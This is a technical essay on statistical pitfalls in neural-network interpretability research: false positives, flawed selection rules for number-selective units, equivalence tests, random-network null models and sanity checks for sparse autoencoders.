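At every age, more neurons are selective than chance predicts, but the margin shrinks with age. The share of selective neurons that preferred two or more dots rose from 4% at three days to 14% at seven, which Luu and colleagues interpret as development. But there is no particular reason to expect false positives to favor one dot. If their preferences were spread evenly over the five numbers, false positives alone would raise this share from 8% to 24%. Both figures are higher than the observed ones, so the estimates in the table are probably too high. Still, a growing share of false positives could produce the same trend.

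Combining a permutation test with Bonferroni correction takes a lot of computing. The smallest p-value that 10,000 shuffles can give is about 0.0001, while a corrected threshold for 17,000 neurons would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which takes at least 1.7 million shuffles per neuron. A faster method is to shuffle the labels once for all the units together, apply the whole selection rule, and count how many units pass. Repeating this a thousand times shows how many selective units chance produces and how much that number varies. With a network, this takes little computing because every shuffle reuses the same activations.

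### 37,632 units but only 768 filters

In the 2019 study, Nasr and colleagues counted each filter once for every position, so their 37,632 units are 768 filters at 49 positions. All 49 copies of a filter share the same weights, and each copy's input covers the whole picture, so the copies respond to much the same dots, slightly shifted. This means the 3,601 selective units are certainly not independent. They could belong to as few as 74 filters or to all 768, and the study reports only the number of units.

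This dependence leaves the expected number at 370 but makes the actual number less predictable. If the units were independent, the number passing by chance would have a standard deviation of 19. If all 49 copies of a filter always passed or failed together, the standard deviation would be 134. Even then, 3,601 units would be 24 standard deviations above the expected number.

Filters can also depend on each other, because they all respond to the same 336 images. For example, if the pictures of 12 dots happened to have unusually tight clusters, many filters could appear to respond to the number 12. Shuffling the labels for the whole layer at once accounts for both kinds of dependence.

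### How a stricter threshold can let units in

Nasr and colleagues' rule requires a unit to pass one test and fail two others. Applying the Bonferroni threshold to all three makes it harder to show an effect of number but easier to show "no significant effect" of stimulus set, because F for stimulus set could be as high as 16 instead of 4.7. A unit with an F of 12 for stimulus set (p of about 0.00001) clearly responds to the differences between the sets. The original rule would exclude this unit, but the corrected rule would include it if its response to number were strong enough.

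It is therefore better to correct only the number test. For the other two, a looser threshold such as 0.05 is stricter because it excludes more units. But a non-significant result does not show that an effect is small, and with more test images a small effect can become significant and exclude the unit. An equivalence test avoids both problems because it can show that an effect is below a stated bound.

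The extra conditions also weaken the guarantee of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Suppose it selects 10,000 units for their response to number, of which 500 are false positives. About 490 of these false positives will pass the other two conditions, because they respond to nothing. If only a third of the 9,500 true positives pass, because most also respond to dot size or spacing, the share of false positives rises from 5% to 13%.

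### Searches through units, layers and features

Many studies of language models set no threshold and take the units with the highest scores. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and keeps the 1% of units with the largest t-statistic. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks units by average precision, a measure of how well their activations rank sentences about a concept above other sentences, and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Such rules return units even from pure noise, and the best scores can still look impressive. With 100 sentences and 37,632 units unrelated to a concept, the best unit's activation will typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with the concept.

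So the existence of the selected units is not a finding, but other facts about them can be. If two unrelated searches each keep 1% of the units, only about 1% of the units on one list should also be on the other, so a large overlap would be informative. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested whether number-tuned units in 17 language models respond similarly to digits and number words, using all the well-tuned units rather than just the best 30. Most of the main results across its four experiments depended on the model's size or family, or on how the researchers selected units.

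Some researchers test every pair of unit and concept for significance. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) does so with a Bonferroni correction, but it calculates p-values by assuming that scores are independent across units and across concepts. Neither assumption is safe, because units in one layer often respond alike and concepts such as "dog" and "animal" overlap.

Choosing the best layer is also a form of multiple testing. If none of a model's 12 layers carries any information, and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one passes at 0.05 is 46%. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) addresses this problem by lowering its false discovery rate threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 when it looks for the layer that best predicts each point in the brain. The stricter threshold helps, but it isn't adjusted for the number of layers.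 A permutation test accounts for that number if it selects the best layer again in every shuffle.

Sparse autoencoders enlarge the search because they can turn one layer into tens of thousands of features. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features related to the sentiment of film reviews. From 32,768 features in a small language model, he kept the 512 most active and gave each a "knockoff", an artificial feature with the same correlations to the other features but no connection to sentiment. He then trained a classifier on all 1,024. A real feature that is no more useful to the classifier than its knockoff is probably a false positive, and the number of knockoffs that are more useful than their originals gives an estimate of the number of false positives. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, this method selected 129 features.

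Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not, but the test cannot show that the 75% carry none. It measures what each feature adds to the other 511, so it can miss an informative feature that duplicates another or whose effect is too weak to detect. The test's guarantee also requires knockoffs that match the real features' distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which doesn't fit a sparse autoencoder's features because they are zero most of the time.

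*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) handles selection more carefully. It takes the 150 highest-ranked features in each of four searches and notes that they all pass its threshold by construction, so it does not report this as a result. It also selects features on one part of the text and tests them on another. The choice of ranking still matters a great deal. When the paper ranks features by how often they are active, every "most interpretable" feature responds most to the word "the".

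Controlling false discoveries doesn't show that a feature affects what the model does. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and then switched them off. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but it fits their general argument that a feature's correlation with behaviour does not determine the effect of intervening on it.

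### Concept vectors and random concepts

A concept activation vector is a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) finds one for stripes by training a linear classifier to separate activations for striped images from activations for random images, then taking the direction in which the two differ. The paper's score for a class such as zebras is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's zebra output. A score of 0.5 means stripes have no consistent effect.

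Kim and colleagues point out that a random set of images also produces a vector. In a layer with more units than there are images, some direction will almost always separate any two sets. They therefore repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, which would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. But someone who tests 20 concepts on 10 classes in 5 layers makes 1,000 comparisons, and at 0.025 should still expect 25 false positives from chance alone.

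Repetition is necessary because scores vary a lot between runs. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) notes that one run may give 0.7 and another 0.5. Using more random images makes the vector more stable, but not always the score. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) explains that each photograph counts fully for or against the concept, however small its effect. When the true effect is near zero, tiny changes in the vector can switch many photographs from one side to the other. The paper replaces this all-or-nothing count with a graded one, so that a photograph with almost no effect counts as about a half.

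The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on pictures of coloured shapes and found that the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Classifiers recognised crosses with over 93% accuracy in both layers. A researcher who tested several layers but reported only one could have reported either a positive or a negative influence.

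Nicolson and colleagues compare each concept with random concepts instead of with a fixed score of 0.5. They train 30 vectors for the concept, train others to separate one random set of images from another, and require the average scores to differ at p < 0.01. This is a better baseline, but all 30 vectors for a concept use the same concept images, so they share whatever is peculiar to those images, while the t-test assumes 30 independent results. If the choice of concept images and the choice of random images contribute equally to the variation in scores, a random set of images labelled "striped" would pass about 40% of the time. To avoid this, a researcher can take many random sets, train 30 vectors for each as if it were a concept, and check whether the real concept's average score lies outside the range of the random sets' averages.

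## Why do selective units disappear when more test images are used?

Nasr and colleagues tested their network with seven images for each combination of number and stimulus set. When Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis with 80 images per combination, they found no number-selective units and concluded that the original finding came from using too few images. The number of images does matter, but adding more would not eliminate false positives. A more likely cause is the selection rule used in both studies, which gets harder to satisfy as the number of images grows.

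### Zhang and Wu's test

Zhang and Wu objected that 336 images are very few for a layer of 37,632 units. They applied the same ANOVA and the same rule to the object-recognition network, but varied the number of images from 5 to 100 per combination. The share of selective units fell from 9.6% with 7 images per combination to about 2% with 20 and zero with 80.

In an untrained version of the network, 12.8% of units passed the selectivity test at the original sample size, a larger share than in the trained network. This share also fell rapidly with more images. The untrained units had the same kind of peaked tuning curves that Nasr and colleagues had compared with those of monkey neurons. With larger samples, the trained network had too few selective units to draw most of these curves, although the units that preferred one, two or four items still had distinct peaks.

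By contrast, in the network that Zhang and Wu trained directly on number, 68.4% of units passed, and about 60% still passed with 100 images per combination. So the rule can select units even when many images are used. But when item sizes varied by 50% more than in training, the share fell steadily as the number of images increased, reaching zero at 100 per combination.

Zhang and Wu conclude that the 2019 claim is incorrect, and that its method would find number-selective units in any untrained network if the sample were small enough. The four reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, mostly agreed. In the published reviews, one thought it "imperative to publish" the critique. The meta-review recommended acceptance because of the critique, but criticised the other part of the paper for overclaiming that the number-trained network could subitize, or recognise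 small numbers at a glance.

One reviewer also raised two points that matter more than the verdict. The reviewer asked why Zhang and Wu had not trained a linear probe, since a network could have a number sense without any number-selective units if the information were spread over many units. The reviewer also asked how strongly the selected units responded to number, since Zhang and Wu had reported no effect sizes. None of the reviewers asked why the share of selective units had fallen to zero instead of 1%.

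### Why false positives would not disappear

About 1% of the units that respond to nothing pass the rule by chance, however many images the researchers use. A larger layer contains more false positives, but they make up the same share of it.

If the 3,601 units had all been false positives, there should have been about 370 of them at both seven and 80 images. The actual count was ten times that at seven images and far lower than that at 80. Small samples might make the p-values inaccurate, in which case the share of selective units could start above 1% and fall towards 1% as the sample grew, but it would not fall below 1%.

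Selective units disappear because two of the conditions for selectivity require non-significant results: one for the effect of stimulus set and one for its interaction with number. More images allow the tests to detect smaller effects, which makes these conditions harder to meet. The test for an effect of number can't explain the fall, because more images make a real effect easier to detect, so units that respond to number will still pass.

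Almost any unit is likely to show an effect of stimulus set and an interaction between set and number, because the sets look different. In Nasr and colleagues' standard set, the dots had a radius of about 7 pixels, so one dot covered about 150 pixels and 30 dots about 4,600. In the first control set, the dots always covered 1,200 pixels in total. Averaged over all 16 numbers, the standard pictures had nearly twice as much dot area as the control pictures. A unit whose activation depends even slightly on total area will therefore respond differently to the two sets. It will also show an interaction, because area rises with number only in the standard set.

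### How a small effect becomes significant

When there are more than two groups, the effect size is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages divided by the scatter within groups. The probability that an ANOVA detects the effect depends on a quantity called the noncentrality parameter:

noncentrality parameter = (effect size)² × number of images

For the three stimulus sets, average F is about 1 plus half the parameter.

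Suppose stimulus set has an effect of 0.1 on a unit, so it accounts for about 1% of the variance in the unit's activation. With 336 images, the noncentrality parameter is 0.01 × 336, or 3.4, and F is 2.7 on average. The rule excludes a unit only if F exceeds about 4.7, so it usually keeps this one. With 3,840 images, which is 80 per combination, the parameter is 38 and F is about 20 on average, so the rule almost always excludes the same unit.

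The table shows the approximate probability that the stimulus-set test excludes a unit, for three effect sizes.

| Images per combination | Total images | Noncentrality parameter for an effect of 0.1 | Excluded if effect is 0.05 | Excluded if effect is 0.1 | Excluded if effect is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 3.4 | 3% | 16% | 77% |
| 20 | 960 | 9.6 | 10% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 1,920 | 19 | 26% | 93% | over 99.9% |
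| 80 | 3,840 | 38 | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 4,800 | 48 | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The interaction test is less sensitive because it spreads the same parameter over 30 degrees of freedom instead of two. For an effect of 0.1, it would exclude about 3% of units at 336 images and 89% at 3,840.

Nuisance effects of this size are enough to produce Zhang and Wu's curve. If every unit that passed at seven images had a stimulus-set effect of 0.125, the share of selective units would fall from 9.6% to 2.2% at 20 images and to zero at 80. Real units will have a range of effects, so 0.125 is not an estimate of their size. But an effect of 0.125 accounts for only 1.5% of the variance in a unit's activation, so the units could have responded mostly to number and still failed the selectivity test.

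This explanation also fits the number-trained network. Its training images came from all three stimulus sets, and four small dots had the same label as four large ones, so training pushed the network to ignore differences between the sets. With 100 images per combination, about 60% of its units passed. Only about 28% could have passed if every unit had kept a stimulus-set effect of even 0.05.

When Zhang and Wu used a wider range of sizes than in training, no units passed the selectivity test at 100 images. Yet the same network gave the right number for 64.2% of such images, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The layer must have carried a good deal of information about number, even though none of its units counted as selective.

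The fall to zero counts against a literal reading of the 2019 claim that the units' responses did not depend on the appearance of the dots, but it does not show that the units failed to respond to number. With enough images, practically every unit turns out to depend on appearance to some extent. Seven images per combination were too few to rule this out, since the test would have missed a stimulus-set effect of 0.1 in 84% of units. Neither study reports the effect sizes needed to tell how much the units depend on appearance.

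### An old mistake in a new place

The underlying error is treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) gives the example of a pain experiment that would miss a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations one time in ten. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (2025) adds that true effects are nearly always different from zero, so a larger sample would probably have made a non-significant effect significant.

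The closest precedent for applying this argument to nuisance variables comes from language research. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, discuss experiments that compare two lists of words, such as animate and inanimate nouns. The lists should not also differ in word length or frequency, so researchers often test for a difference and treat the lists as matched if the result is not significant. Sassenhagen and Alday point out that such a test can miss large differences when the lists are short and detect trivial ones when the lists are long. Nasr and colleagues' rule has the first problem at seven images per combination and the second at 80.

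The mistake is common. Sassenhagen and Alday found 86 articles in the journal *Brain & Language* that reported properties of their stimuli or participants. Of these, 58 tested the properties for significance, and 47 of the 58 treated a non-significant result as showing a match.

Sassenhagen and Alday object mainly to testing the stimuli themselves instead of testing whether a nuisance variable affects the result. The ANOVA is closer to what they recommend, because it tests whether stimulus set affects a unit's activation. But the rule then treats a non-significant result as showing no effect, which they also criticise.

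The same thing can happen with a language model. A researcher might call a unit selective for truth because its activation differs significantly between true and false sentences but not between topics. With ten times as many sentences, the effect of topic might well become significant too, and the unit would no longer count as selective for truth.

### What the sample is when the network has no noise

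A neuron in a monkey's brain responds a little differently each time the monkey sees the same picture, so researchers repeat each condition many times and average the responses. Limited recording time keeps the samples small. Nasr and colleagues copied their sample sizes from these experiments, but recording time doesn't limit tests on their network. The network also has no noise, so its activations vary only between pictures.

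The sample therefore consists of images, not trials, and showing the network the same image twice adds no information. Running each of the 336 images through the network ten times and counting the results as 3,360 observations would raise every F value more than elevenfold and make a unit with no real selectivity appear selective. Near-identical images cause a milder form of the same problem, as do test sentences for a language model that all come from one template.

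More images give a better estimate of a unit's average response over all the pictures that the image-generating program could make. With unlimited images, the estimate would be exact and every nonzero effect would be significant. The p-value would then be useless for assessing a unit, but the effect size would converge to a fixed value.

That value still depends on the researcher's choices. If the program places dots more randomly, the scatter grows and every effect size shrinks. Adding noise to the network often has the same effect, which may help explain why Nasr and Nieder's study of zero seems to conflict with Zhang and Wu's result. Nasr and Nieder used 40 images per combination and 10.5% of units still passed, whereas Zhang and Wu's curve had already fallen to about 2% at 20 images.

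However, Nasr and Nieder had only 15 combinations, so they used 600 images in total, fewer than the 960 that Zhang and Wu used at 20 per combination. Their added noise and identical pictures of zero dots would also make an effect of stimulus set harder to detect. The two results may therefore be compatible, but it is hard to be sure without effect sizes.

### Networks that classify number with almost no selective units

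Zhang and Wu's object-recognition network was trained on photographs but tested on white dots. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, considered whether this mismatch could also explain the missing units, since the network might have represented number only in images more like its training photographs.

To test this, Brandes and colleagues generated pictures of everyday things such as bottles and doughnuts on grey backgrounds, and used them for both training and testing. They trained networks similar in design to the 2019 one to name the objects, classify their number, or do both. They then used three sets of test pictures. The first was like the training pictures, with objects that shrank as their number grew so that the total area stayed constant. In the second, the objects did not shrink. The third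 showed ten kinds of object that the networks had never seen.

They then applied the ANOVA rule to 16,000 images, 1,000 for each number. In the final layer, which again had 37,632 units, the rule selected:

- 147 units (0.39%) in the object network
- 19 units (0.05%) in the number network
- 71 units (0.19%) in the combined network.

All three counts are well below the 370 units that would pass if no unit responded to anything. Their order is also the reverse of what we would expect if they measured number sense. The number network had the fewest selective units, but on pictures like its training images its F1 score for number was 0.64, and the combined network scored 0.69. Guessing among 16 numbers would give about 0.06. The object network had the most selective units, but Brandes and colleagues could recover number from its layers only poorly.

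The counts don't establish Brandes and colleagues' conclusion that the networks represent number in the joint activity of many units, not in single units tuned to particular numbers, though that conclusion may be right. With 16,000 images, a stimulus-set effect of 0.03 has an 82% chance of excluding a unit, although it accounts for less than a thousandth of the variance in the unit's activation. The number network could contain many units that respond strongly to number and very slightly to the kind of picture, and the rule would reject nearly all of them. The networks classified number less accurately on the two unfamiliar sets, so their units probably responded somewhat differently to the three sets.

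The small count in the object network is weak evidence for the same reason. The researchers also recovered number poorly from that network, which is better evidence that it had little sense of number, though this result may depend on the task. Brandes and colleagues note that another group did recover number from an object-trained network, but with six widely spaced numbers instead of 16 close ones. In that study, accuracy improved after the researchers removed the supposedly number-selective units.

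### The rule selects different units in small and large samples

Adding images changes which units pass as well as how many. The table compares two made-up units. Unit A responds strongly to number and slightly to stimulus set. Unit B responds slightly to number and not at all to stimulus set. Neither unit has an interaction between number and stimulus set.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of number | 1.0 (50% of variance) | 0.15 (2% of variance) |
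| Effect of stimulus set | 0.1 (under 1% of variance) | 0 |
| Probability of passing with 336 images | 83% | 14% |
| Probability of passing with 3,840 images | under 0.1% | 98% |

Most people would call unit A a better number detector than unit B. With 336 images, the rule usually selects unit A rather than unit B, but with 3,840 images it almost always rejects unit A and selects unit B. As the sample grows further, only units on which stimulus set has no effect are certain to remain candidates, and a trained network may have no such units.

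Both 9.6% and zero depend on how strongly the units respond to number, how strongly they respond to everything else, and how many images the researchers used, so neither figure is an estimate of how much of the network is devoted to number. Comparing two networks by this percentage is risky even at the same sample size, because more scatter in one network's activations could hide its nuisance effects and raise its percentage.

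### Measuring effects instead of counting significant ones

Hentschke and Stuettgen (2011) describe a long-running call to report effect sizes alongside or instead of p-values, and apply it to neuroscience. For an ANOVA, the usual effect size is eta squared, the share of the total variance in a unit's activation that is explained by number. The NeurIPS reviewer asked Zhang and Wu for this measure.

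Eta squared is too high in small samples, because chance differences between the averages also count as variance explained. With 336 images and 16 numbers, a unit that does not respond to number will have an eta squared of about 4.5% on average. With 4,800 images, the figure is 0.3%. Omega squared corrects for this by subtracting the amount that chance would contribute:

omega squared = (SS for number − 15 × scatter) / (total SS + scatter)

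SS stands for sum of squares, the scatter is the average variance within groups, and 15 is the number of numerosities minus one. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), a study of monkeys, selected neurons whose omega squared was above the 99th percentile of values from shuffled data. That cut-off is still a significance test, so with more data it will include neurons with weaker selectivity. But omega squared itself shows how weak that selectivity is, and researchers can also calculate it for stimulus set and the interaction.

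Each effect size needs a confidence interval, because the true effect may be large even when a small sample gives a small estimate. Suppose F for stimulus set is exactly 1, the average for a unit with no effect. With 336 images, the upper 95% confidence limit for the effect size is about 0.15, and a unit with an effect that large would almost always be excluded in a test with 3,840 images. If F is still 1 with 3,840 images, the limit falls to about 0.045. Neither result is significant, but only the larger sample provides evidence that the effect is small.

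In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses the largest nuisance effect that would still be acceptable. The test assumes that the effect is at least that large, rather than absent, and the unit passes only if the data make this assumption implausible. A small sample therefore no longer helps a unit pass.

With a bound of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.01, the numbers work out as follows for the stimulus-set test:

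- With 336 images, F would have to be below about 0.05. Even a unit with no effect of stimulus set would pass only about 5% of the time.
- With 3,840 images, F would have to be below about 7.9, and a unit with no effect would pass more than 99.9% of the time.

In the larger sample, a unit with an F of 6 has a statistically significant effect of stimulus set, since the significance threshold is 4.6. It also passes the equivalence test, because the effect, though real, is smaller than the bound. The original rule would exclude this unit.

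Showing that an effect is small takes a lot of data. For a unit with no nuisance effects to have a 90% chance of passing, the stimulus-set test needs about 1,900 images and the interaction test about 4,000. Generating that many images for a network is easy, but using that many with a monkey may be impractical, which is a reason for network studies not to copy the sample sizes of animal experiments.

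Choosing the bound is harder than running the test. Unit A would usually fail a fixed bound of 0.1, although its response to stimulus set is only a tenth as large as its response to number. It is more sensible to set the bound relative to the effect of number. For example, a researcher might require that switching between stimulus sets changes the activation by less than adding one item does. Sassenhagen and Alday make a similar suggestion for experiments on perception, where differences too small for people to notice can guide the choice. The researcher should choose the bound before looking at the results, since it is easy to find one that gives the desired number of units.

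Finally, researchers can repeat the whole analysis at several sample sizes and plot the results, as Zhang and Wu did. Effect sizes should level off as the sample grows, but the count of significant units may not. If the units respond to nothing, the count should stay near 1% at every sample size, and a fall below that level suggests that units are failing the conditions that require non-significance. Plotting the three conditions separately helps show which ones the units fail. Zhang and Wu's curve combines them, so it can't show directly whether the units failed because of stimulus set or the interaction, but the same activations would be enough to find out.

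## Would an untrained network pass the same test?

A significance test can show that a unit responds to number, but not that training produced the response. Using Nasr and colleagues' sample size, Zhang and Wu found more selective units in an untrained network than in a trained one. To see what training contributed, researchers need to run the same analysis on a null model, which lacks whatever the claim is about but otherwise resembles the real network or dataset as closely as possible. If the null model gives the same result, the result is not evidence for the claim.

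### What different null models test

Some null models apply only to language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. A stack of blocks then processes the embeddings and combines information from different tokens. Training changes both the embeddings and the weights in the blocks, so a researcher can randomise one and keep the trained values of the other.

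| Null model | What stays the same | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Network and inputs | Whether the activations are related to the concept at all |
| Fully random weights | Architecture and inputs | Whether the trained weights matter |
| Permuted trained weights | Architecture, inputs and the weight values in each layer | Whether the arrangement of the weights matters |
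| Random blocks | Architecture, inputs and trained embeddings | Whether the trained blocks add anything to the embeddings |
| Random rotation | All the information in a layer | Whether the individual units are special |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything the network had learned by then | When in training the result appears |

The permutation test described earlier, which shuffles the labels, is easy to pass because any property of the input that correlates with the concept is enough. The raw pixels of a dot picture would also pass.

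Random weights can be drawn in several ways, and the choice affects the result. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained language models with two kinds of random model. One had the weights from the start of training. The other had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each part of the model. On several measures, the second kind was closer to the trained model. Some of the difference between a network and its own starting point may therefore come from the size of the weights rather than from anything they encode. Permuting the trained weights, as Jang and colleagues did with AlexNet, gives an even closer match because it keeps every value, including any unusually large ones.

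A random rotation replaces each unit in a layer with a random mixture of all the units, while leaving the distances between activations unchanged. An ordinary linear probe does exactly as well after the rotation as before, so this null model can't be used to test whether a concept is readable, only to test claims about single units. Bau and colleagues used it this way and found that mixing AlexNet's units left far fewer concept detectors.

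A partly trained checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, has already learned something, so it is not strictly a null model. It can still provide evidence against a claim. For example, if the number of selective units stopped changing early in training while object recognition kept improving, better object recognition would be a poor explanation for the units.

Researchers have to repeat the whole analysis, including the selection of units, on whichever null model they choose. If they select units in the trained network and then test the units at the same positions in a random one, the random network will look worse than it is.

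### From null results to a p-value

Random networks differ from each other, so one is not enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends drawing a number of null models, B, and calculating:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on a trained network gets the number of dots right 85% of the time. The researcher makes 99 random networks and trains the same kind of probe on each. Three of those probes reach 85% or more, so the p-value is (1 + 3) / (99 + 1), or 0.04.

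The added ones count the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be another draw, equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it would be in the top four 4% of the time. The same reasoning works for any B.

The number of null models, B, limits how small the p-value can be, as the number of shuffles does in a permutation test. The minimum is about 0.048 with 20 null models and 0.0099 with 100. Testing 12 layers at a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.05 would require at least 239. Comparing only the best layer of each network, trained or random, requires fewer null models.

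The p-value also doesn't show how much better the trained network is. If the trained network scores 85%, the p-value is 0.01 whether the 99 random networks all score between 60% and 62% or all score between 82% and 84%. Researchers should therefore also report the gap between the trained network's score and the random networks' mean score, either directly or as a z-score, which divides the gap by the standard deviation of the random networks' scores.

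These tests need little computing by the standards of the field because the null models don't have to be trained. For some of them, such as a rotation, the researcher can reuse stored activations.

### Probes on random language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

The first task was to predict whether a film review was positive. The researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe on each layer. The probes on every layer of the trained model were far more accurate than guessing, but no layer's accuracy was distinguishable from that of the random networks.

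BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and the test may have had little power to detect a difference. BERT's activations at each layer consist of 768 numbers, and a linear probe with that many inputs can fit almost any labelling of the 900 sentences it was trained on in each round. Without regularisation, such a probe will partly memorise its training sentences, whichever network produced the activations. The result does show that accuracy above 50% is very weak evidence of what BERT learned.

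The second task was to name the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers did significantly better than the random networks. Their advantage over the random networks was also much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag.

Random networks do well at this task because a word such as "the" nearly always has the same part of speech, and a probe can still recognise the word after it has passed through random weights. So the other layers of BERT do contain information about parts of speech, but the comparison shows no detectable improvement over what a random network passes along.

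In the third task, the researchers gave place names to Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude. They measured success by R-squared, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. For this task they randomised only the blocks and kept the trained embeddings.

The embeddings alone gave an R-squared of about 0.45, so nearly half the variation in location was predictable before any block had processed the names. With random blocks, R-squared fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random blocks in the early layers and clearly better by the final layers, with a z-score of about 25. *Dead Salmons* concludes that the model eventually learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain.

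The z-score makes this gain look bigger than it is. Random blocks lose information with each layer, so by the last layer a trained model could beat them just by preserving what was in the embeddings. The increase over 0.45 would better measure what the blocks add. The 0.45 also reflects learning, because training produced the embeddings. Keeping the trained embeddings while randomising the blocks separates what the blocks learned from what the embeddings learned. Testing whether the model as a whole learned any geography would require randomising the embeddings too.

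### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder has to be trained even when the network it analyses is random, so it is easy to mistake the autoencoder's learning for the network's.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they used the trained version, the version from before training, and random versions with and without the trained embeddings. As a control that ought to fail, they also used the trained model but replaced each token with new random noise every time it appeared, so the activations carried no consistent information about the text.

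A language model then wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection scoring gave similar results. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

The features themselves differed, though, when Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens strongly activated each one. Features in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range. That range grew in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and its description can easily score well, but the feature mostly reflects the input.

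Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find more than this in trained models. They also point to two earlier results in which trained models clearly did better, one with single-layer language models and one with models trained on chess games. In chess, important concepts such as a knight fork don't correspond to particular tokens, so a random network can't get them by passing tokens along. This suggests that a random network will match a trained one more closely on concepts that amount to a list of words than on concepts that are hard to read from the input.

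### Autoencoders that are partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores the direction that each feature adds to the reconstructed activations. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions on a language model that was itself fully trained:

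- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, but the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move only until their cosine similarity to their starting point falls to 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.

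They report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The baselines score 0.87 on feature interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. In the editing test, they change features to make the model give, for example, a different country for Paris without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

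But these scores come from more than one baseline. The table shows results for one common type of autoencoder on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
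| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline came close to the trained autoencoder on every measure. The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder, which did much worse than the trained autoencoder at editing. The 0.73 for editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. The soft-frozen decoder's features were also nearly as interpretable as the trained ones, while only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

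The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restriction therefore lets each direction reach a similarity to a real feature that is nearly 30 times the typical chance level.

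Another of Korznikov and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They tightened the restriction and measured editing again:

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Largest similarity to a new direction | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.56 |

The first three scores differ by no more than the variation between training runs, but the last is clearly lower. Editing seems to need learned directions, even if training has not moved them far. By contrast, the score for probing with one feature barely changed, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' suspicion about that measure. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will predict almost any concept by chance.

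"Match" is also too strong for the overall results. Across two language models, three layers and several kinds of baseline, the fully trained autoencoder explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons do not show that the two were equal, because there were only three training runs of each kind and showing equality would take an equivalence test.

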